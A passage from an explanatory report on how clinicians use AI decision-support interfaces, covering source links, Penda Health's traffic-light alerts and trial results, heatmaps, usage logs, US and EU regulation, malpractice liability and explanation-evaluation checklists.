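Source links don't help readers find omissions, because they are attached only to sentences that appear in the summary. Suppose a record contains 20 facts that the next doctor needs. The summary has 16 sentences, of which 15 each correctly state a different one of those facts and one has no support. Its precision, the share of its sentences that are correct, is 15/16, or 94%. Its recall, the share of the needed facts that it includes, is 15/20, or 75%. A doctor who opens all 16 links will find the unsupported sentence, but nothing on the screen shows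 which five facts are missing, and one of them might be a penicillin allergy.

An interface could also shade every part of the record that no sentence in the summary cites. This would make omissions visible, but a summary should leave out most of a long record, so the doctor would have a lot of shaded text to look through.

It is hard to predict how often doctors would open the links. Opening all 16 at ten seconds each would take nearly three minutes, and most would confirm what the summary states. The closest evidence is from Han and colleagues' radiograph experiment, where participants left most wrong advice unchecked despite having an evidence button. A hospital can easily count clicks, but doctors may click mainly on sentences they already doubt. A better test would be to put false sentences and omissions into summaries and count how many of each the doctors find.

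A model that writes references to medical literature from memory can invent them. One that searches first will usually cite a real paper, but the paper may not support the claim. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of GPT-4o's individual medical statements lacked support in the sources it cited, even when it could search the web. Even a paper that supports the claim may not apply to the patient. For example, a trial in people under 75 does not establish the right dose for an 88-year-old with failing kidneys. Checking a citation means reading part of the paper, which takes far longer than listening to a few seconds of a recording.

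### Traffic-light alerts in Kenyan clinics

If clinicians will not check every sentence, the software can direct their attention to the few points that seem most serious. AI Consult does this at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree.

The first version, introduced in February 2024, worked on request. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how the officer pressed a button and chose one of several prompts. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how the second version, from January 2025, runs without a request.

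1. The officer types in a field of the electronic record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to read and acknowledge before continuing.

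Penda's staff set the threshold for each colour by rewriting the instructions to the model. They made missing vital signs a red alert, but relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history after it produced too many interruptions. They also changed when the software checked the record. At first it did so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back.

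Each check follows the officer's own entry, so the officer makes a first judgement at every stage. But the model receives only what the officer has typed. A green tick means that the model found no cause for concern in the record, and it can't warn about a symptom that the patient mentioned but the officer didn't write down.

Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The reviewers judged care from the officers' notes, so fuller notes could explain some of the difference. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. These officers may have learned to give better care, or to record it in a way that triggered fewer red alerts. At follow-up,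 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same network. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned referral to a hospital.

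Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients when officers had the tool and 2.0% when they did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the records more highly when officers had the tool. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups.

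The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians respond to alerts. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision clinically unjustified in 716 cases, which must include at least 521 of the 805 in which the officer did not fully follow the advice.

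The main problem with these alerts was therefore underreliance. The pop-up made sure officers saw the advice, but in most cases they acted on only part of it or none. This may help explain why largely sound advice did not clearly reduce treatment failure, though the trial was not designed to test that. The panel may have judged some officers too harshly, because a written record does not always show why an officer did not follow the advice, for example when a patient could not afford a test.

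## Why these interfaces are seldom used

At Penda Health, red alerts opened on top of the patient's record, so every officer saw them. But most interfaces that researchers design never reach a clinician's screen. Some simple displays are now common, so medicine's slow adoption of AI, which researchers often blame, only partly explains this.

### What clinicians already have on their screens

Estimates of how many clinicians use AI vary widely. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite a report that 64% of US medical professionals have not adopted AI. The American Medical Association found that 66% of the physicians it surveyed in 2024 used AI in some form, up from 38% a year earlier. Much depends on what counts as AI, since a doctor who drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a user. *AI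 and clinicians growing together* compares a 2025 survey with one from 2020 and finds that reported use of decision support has shifted from drug doses and risk estimates towards diagnosis. The later survey covered more countries and professions, which could explain part of the shift. None of these figures describes what the clinicians saw on the screen.

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, reviewed the public summaries of 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage products, which move suspicious scans to the front of the queue. FDA rules do not allow triage products to mark the suspected area, so at least 59% of the products offered no explanation. Most of the explanations that were offered showed a location, such as with a box or a heatmap.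 Five products described a finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements, one showed similar cases, and none showed altered images. The FDA has authorised hundreds more AI devices since then, so these proportions may have changed.

FDA rules probably influence which products companies build. The main study the FDA requires for a triage product tests the software alone, which is cheaper than a reader study. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage products. A radiologist using one sees that the software has flagged the scan but has to find the reason without help.

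Clearance allows a company to sell a product but doesn't show that hospitals use it. Some evidence suggests that radiologists use simple displays once they have them. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest radiographs every day for four years and read about 31 such images a day. The radiologists wanted heatmaps, confidence levels and an uncluttered screen. One said, "We’ve learned what it often gets wrong and check those again", but that knowledge came from long experience with one product, not from its display. The researchers recruited only radiologists with at least three years of use, so the interviews can't show how common daily use is. They also can't show whether the heatmaps helped anyone catch an error.

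Some displays are widely used in biology, contrary to the claim of underuse. Two-dimensional maps of cells are routine in single-cell research, and AlphaFold's confidence colours are routine among people who work with protein structures.

The claim fits interactive tools much better. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) sorts 542 published visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in AI. Of these, 90 concern health and 49 concern biology. Across all fields, 87 let users test what-if questions. Nobody seems to have counted how many reached routine use. A few did reach real users. *AI-Centered Grand Challenges in Visual Analytics for Healthcare* (Bernard, Gotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive risk estimator for cancer patients that its developers revised after clinicians had worked with it.

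### The time that checking takes

Heatmaps began as a debugging aid for AI developers, as Chanda and colleagues point out. Clinicians usually can't spend an afternoon on one image, as a developer can. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) concludes that some health professionals would need a lot of time to understand a model well enough to trust it.

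The measured delay from adding an explanation can be small. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. They took 17.2 seconds per image with the AI's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds when they also had an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported *p* value of 0.66 implies a margin of error of more than ten seconds either way, so the result is consistent with no delay, but also with one long enough to frustrate clinicians who have many patients to see.

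As with cognitive forcing, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, but also on how many of its errors the explanation reveals. Suppose that reading an explanation takes *t* seconds, that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and that the explanation lets the clinician catch an additional share *g* of those errors. The reading time for each additional error caught is

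*t* / (*e* × *g*).

If an explanation takes ten seconds to read, the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the explanations reveal a tenth of its errors, a clinician spends about 33 minutes reading for each error found. That is a good use of time if the error is a missed cancer, but probably not if it is a harmless cyst. If the model improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases, finding an error takes nearly three hours. Explanations therefore become harder to justify as models improve, unless the explanations improve too.

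The value of *g* is the least certain of these numbers. The experiments with clinicians gave no clear sign that heatmaps raise it above zero, and if it is zero, any time spent checking is wasted. Clinicians can't observe *g* themselves because they rarely learn which errors a check prevented, but they notice every delay.

### Tools that clinicians have to go and find

Clinicians are more likely to use a tool that appears in software they already have open. The best evidence comes from usage logs, though most cover older or simpler systems than those in this report.

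*State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice*, a scoping review, covers dashboards that don't use AI and show clinicians how well they follow good practice. In one trial, 28% of clinicians opened the dashboard at least once in nine months. In another, monthly users fell from 40 in February to 30 in April, and to 20 in May, after the trial's active period had ended. In a third study, half of the general practitioners looked at a report on the web, but 90% signed up to receive it by email, presumably because an email comes to them.

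The clinicians who opened the first dashboard prescribed less often for respiratory infections than the control group (42% compared with 50%). But they chose to open it and may already have been more careful prescribers, so the difference doesn't show that more use would have helped more patients.

Putting a prediction in the patient's record places it where clinicians can see it. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a hospital system that did this in May 2020. Over three weeks, the score appeared in 1,122 patient lists, and clinicians opened 3,374 summary reports that included it, or about 160 a day. They may have opened many of these reports to see other data, so the count does not show how often anyone read the score.

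Doctors may not open a tool even when it is built into software they already use. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (2017) describes a trial in which a plug-in notified general practitioners when it had advice about a patient. Over nine months it sent 3,848 notifications, and the doctors opened the advice 188 times (5%). They accepted it 32 times and dismissed it 44 times. Too many alerts can't explain the low use, because the average doctor got about one every two working days. Activity was highest in the first month and then declined steadily. Some doctors opened nearly every notification and others opened none. Officers used Penda's first version much more often, pressing its button in about 60% of visits, which suggests that the setting and the advice itself matter at least as much as the position on the screen.

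Interactive tools are harder to build into clinical software than a flag or a score. A triage flag only has to send one piece of information from the model to the radiologist's list. A what-if control has to fetch the patient's current values, run the model again with one of them changed, and return the result while the doctor waits. Every time the laboratory changes a unit or the vendor retrains the model, someone has to check that the screen still shows the right numbers. Studies of these interfaces seldom report the cost of this work, so it is hard to say how often money is the deciding obstacle.

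Visualisation researchers have long known about the problem. Bernard and colleagues report on a 2025 workshop on visual analytics in healthcare, where more than 40 people discussed what holds the field back. They cite a 2015 list of open problems that included fitting tools into clinical work, and consider many of them still unsolved. The participants were all academics, from doctoral students to professors, so a hospital's IT department might have named different obstacles.

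### Prototypes and proof

Researchers can publish a new tool without showing that it helps anyone. Chatzimparmpas classes 424 of the 542 techniques as aimed at practitioners or experts in a field such as medicine. Yet 196 had no evaluation, and only 27 had what he calls a comparative evaluation. The share without an evaluation is lower than in the survey's 2020 edition, so practice is improving. His own seven dashboards, which he describes as proofs of concept, earned him a prize in 2024 for the best doctoral dissertation in the field. The prize was a reasonable reward for good research, but hospitals can't install a proof of concept, and there is no comparable prize for keeping a tool running for ten years.

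Even when researchers evaluate these tools, they often leave open whether the tools help. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) describes how Hariharan Subramonyam and Jessica Hullman examined 52 papers on visualisation tools for people who build or check machine-learning models. Only a third of the papers reported whether using the tool had changed a model's performance. The rest relied on experts' opinions or on hypothetical benefits. The experts were often few, and had often helped to design the tool. The papers covered machine learning in general, so the proportion might be different in medicine, but the tool for editing risk curves described earlier fits the pattern.

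Explanations of medical images have also often gone unassessed by clinicians. When Ud Din and colleagues selected studies for their review, they rejected 90 papers because no health professional had judged the explanations, and kept 51. These figures probably understate how often researchers leave clinicians out. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned physicians or radiologists together with surveys or questionnaires, which would have excluded most papers without any clinicians.

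Only 12 of the 51 studies appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians. The reviewers suggest that this contributes to the gap between research and use. It may, but few radiologists choose their own software after reading a journal, and hospitals that buy a product rely on the vendor, their own tests and the advice of other hospitals. The count is therefore better evidence of where researchers seek recognition than of why these interfaces are seldom used.

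This stems from a disagreement between health scientists and visualisation researchers about what counts as evidence, which von Wyl and Bernard (2025) describe in *Grand Challenge* from their experience of working together. Health scientists choose and register a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. They want an effect size with a confidence interval, confirmed on patients from other hospitals. Visualisation researchers usually explore data someone else has collected and change their questions as patterns emerge. They judge a tool by whether people find it usable and discover things with it.

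The two groups could judge a tool like AICare by different evidence. Its designers could point to clinicians who noticed an odd summary or a surprising weight and learned something from it. A health scientist would ask how many wrong predictions the clinicians caught compared with a control group. Both kinds of evidence are reasonable to consider, but a hospital that is responsible for patients will normally ask for the comparison. Participants in a workshop reported by Bernard and colleagues similarly noted that explainability often comes second to validated outcomes in clinical practice. Jürgen Bernard wrote both papers with different colleagues, so they are not fully independent evidence.

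Von Wyl and Bernard want universities to give credit for work across the two fields, through new kinds of publication and different criteria for judging careers. They also complain each new collaboration tends to start from scratch. These are experienced researchers' opinions, and nobody has tested whether different incentives would put more tools into hospitals.

### What clinicians ask to know about a model

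Designers may also be explaining the wrong thing. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They had invited 26 clinicians, and eight of those who declined said they had no time.

The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether a model suited the patient in front of them. They asked where its training data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out. They found the AUC hard to interpret and wanted measures related to clinical decisions. They also wanted specific warnings about when not to use the model. All of this should appear in their existing software, with a short version first and details that a doctor can open.

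The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished curative treatment. Zhao and colleagues reportedly used it to guide the choice of first treatment and got poor recommendations. The model may have been working as its developers intended, so a heatmap or a list of feature contributions would not have revealed the mistake, but a line at the top of the screen saying "only for patients who have completed treatment" might have.

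The team showed participants three existing formats for describing a model, including Model Facts, a one-page summary for clinicians that resembles the facts label on a medicine. Each format had strengths, but participants thought none was sufficient alone.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same 16 interviews to examine how clinicians decide what is worth knowing and who is responsible. Clinicians cared less about how a model works than about what to do with its output, while AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance. Clinicians also described learning about a system by trying it out, much as the Thai radiologists learned where theirs tended to fail. The interviewed clinicians largely left questions of trust and responsibility to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational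 support if something went wrong.

The participants all worked in specialised or university hospitals, and the meal experiment showed that what people ask for does not always help them. Still, developers can meet the request for information about the training patients without solving any of the problems with heatmaps.

### Laws about what the user must be able to see

US law gives some developers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions.

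1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

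Software that suggests an antibiotic from blood results might qualify if it shows the doctor the results it used and the guideline it followed. A model that reads radiographs fails the first condition, however good its explanation is, so the exemption gives its developer no reason to add a heatmap. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also excluded software for urgent decisions, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. It relaxed the guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

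The fourth condition concerns what a professional *can* review, but the experiment with the evidence button showed that a professional does not always review what is available. A developer can meet the condition without measuring whether anyone catches a wrong recommendation.

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required makers of certified health-record software to let users see up to 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, training data and how well it performed in tests. This is close to what the Dutch clinicians asked for. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

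The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output, and must supply instructions that state each system's accuracy and known limits. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand, override or stop them, and can remain aware of automation bias. The act sets no test of whether those people detect errors.

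These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through medical-device law, which could make the new date matter less. A company designing an interface today therefore can't be sure which rules it will have to meet.

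### Blame for a missed finding

Doctors also have to consider that an interface's output could be used against them in court. In a US malpractice case, the jury decides whether the doctor took as much care as a reasonable colleague would have. If an AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the software has a record of that, and a heatmap over the missed spot would be persuasive evidence.

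An experiment with mock jurors suggests that this worry is realistic. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that jurors were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed than when no AI was involved. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms tended to weaken this effect. An interface that shows the AI's error rate could therefore protect a radiologist who had good reason to overrule the AI.

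In another mock-jury experiment, 282 people considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality that an AI had detected. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

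The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were judging the radiologist's effort rather than the outcome. A design that requires a first reading before the AI's result appears would therefore give the radiologist some legal protection, as well as guard against anchoring. That legal protection would be limited, because more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages may be different in court.

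Radiologists who fear this kind of case could over-rely on the software by following every flag, or they could prefer software that records less of what it showed them. Neither experiment measured how liability changes the way clinicians work.

### Whether low use is a sensible response

One could argue that hospitals that decline to buy these interfaces are acting on the evidence, if heatmaps rarely help clinicians catch errors and nobody has shown that interactive tools do. On this view, the problem is that the tools do not help, and campaigns to increase their use would waste clinicians' time.

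Participants in the ultrasound experiment were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice after they had tried it. Their average comfort rating on a five-point scale fell from 4.30 before the experiment to 3.50 after it, a change that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

Clinicians can also have good reasons to skip an explanation. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022) reports interviews about CONCERN, a system that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. Some clinicians did not need a detailed explanation because the score was only one part of their assessment. One physician called it "an extra data point" and a reason to double-check their own judgement. A warning that only prompts a doctor to re-examine the patient needs less explanation than a drug recommendation, because the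 doctor will examine the patient whether or not the warning is explained.

Evidence does not fully explain low use, because clinicians value some tools with little evidence behind them and neglect others that give good advice. The Thai radiologists value heatmaps, although the experiments give little reason to think that heatmaps reveal errors. Penda's officers seldom followed red alerts in full, although most of the advice was sound. The general practitioners in the stroke trial left 95% of the notifications unopened, so in most cases they could not have weighed the advice. Some may have decided after reading the first few that the advice was not worth reading, which would fit the steady decline in use, but this cannot explain why other doctors never opened one.

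The argument is strongest for hospitals deciding whether to buy an interactive tool, because they can ask for proof and at present will seldom get it. It is weaker for individual clinicians, whose behaviour during the working day seems to depend more on time, habit and where the tool appears.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Better testing should help if weak evidence is part of the problem. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) offers a 14-item checklist, based on interviews and earlier studies, for researchers who develop or evaluate explanations for clinical software. The checklist starts with the purpose of the explanation, because one meant for debugging a model needs different tests from one meant for the bedside.

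For three items, clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance to the task, agreement with clinical reasoning, and whether clinicians can act on them. The checklist recommends asking several experts and reporting how much their answers vary. For other items, researchers should measure and report how often explanations are correct where the truth is known, and whether different explanation methods agree. They should also compare the main contributors to correct predictions with those to wrong ones, which might expose a pattern behind the model's errors.

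CLIX-M has two weaknesses. First, it favours explanations that match what clinicians already think, which could hide a fault in the model, as with the insulin system. Second, Brankovic and colleagues advise showing users only inputs that are highly relevant and that they can act on. This would exclude length of stay, for example, which raises the predicted risk of deterioration but which a doctor can't change. By the same reasoning, a designer might leave out a patient's asthma, and a doctor would then never see that the pneumonia model treated it as protective.

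Second, no item requires a test of whether clinicians make better decisions or reject more wrong advice with the explanation. A tool could do well on all 14 items and leave the resistance rate unchanged. The researchers call the checklist provisional, illustrate it with hypothetical examples, and want a wider panel of experts to revise it.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2026) proposes a framework that tests whether explanations help people perform a task better, but only as the last step, because such experiments are expensive. Researchers first use data they already have to check whether the explanations are consistent, then whether they are plausible, and then whether they reflect what the model does. Only explanations that pass go on to the experiment. The paper tries the framework on heatmaps for artificial mammograms. The order makes sense, but a strict plausibility check could reject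 a heatmap that correctly reveals a model's implausible reasoning.

Other researchers have worked on getting explanations into the software that clinicians already use. Pathologists may run several AI products on one slide, and each might draw its heatmap in different colours. *Joining forces for pathology diagnostics with AI assistance* describes the EMPAIA initiative's prototype standard, in which each product sends the slide-viewing software the values behind its heatmap and a description of what they mean, instead of a finished picture. The software then chooses the colours, so that the same colour can mean the same thing in every product, and pathologists can adjust the display to the stain on the slide. The software could also apply one colour scale to every patient. The initiative still has to test the design with users.
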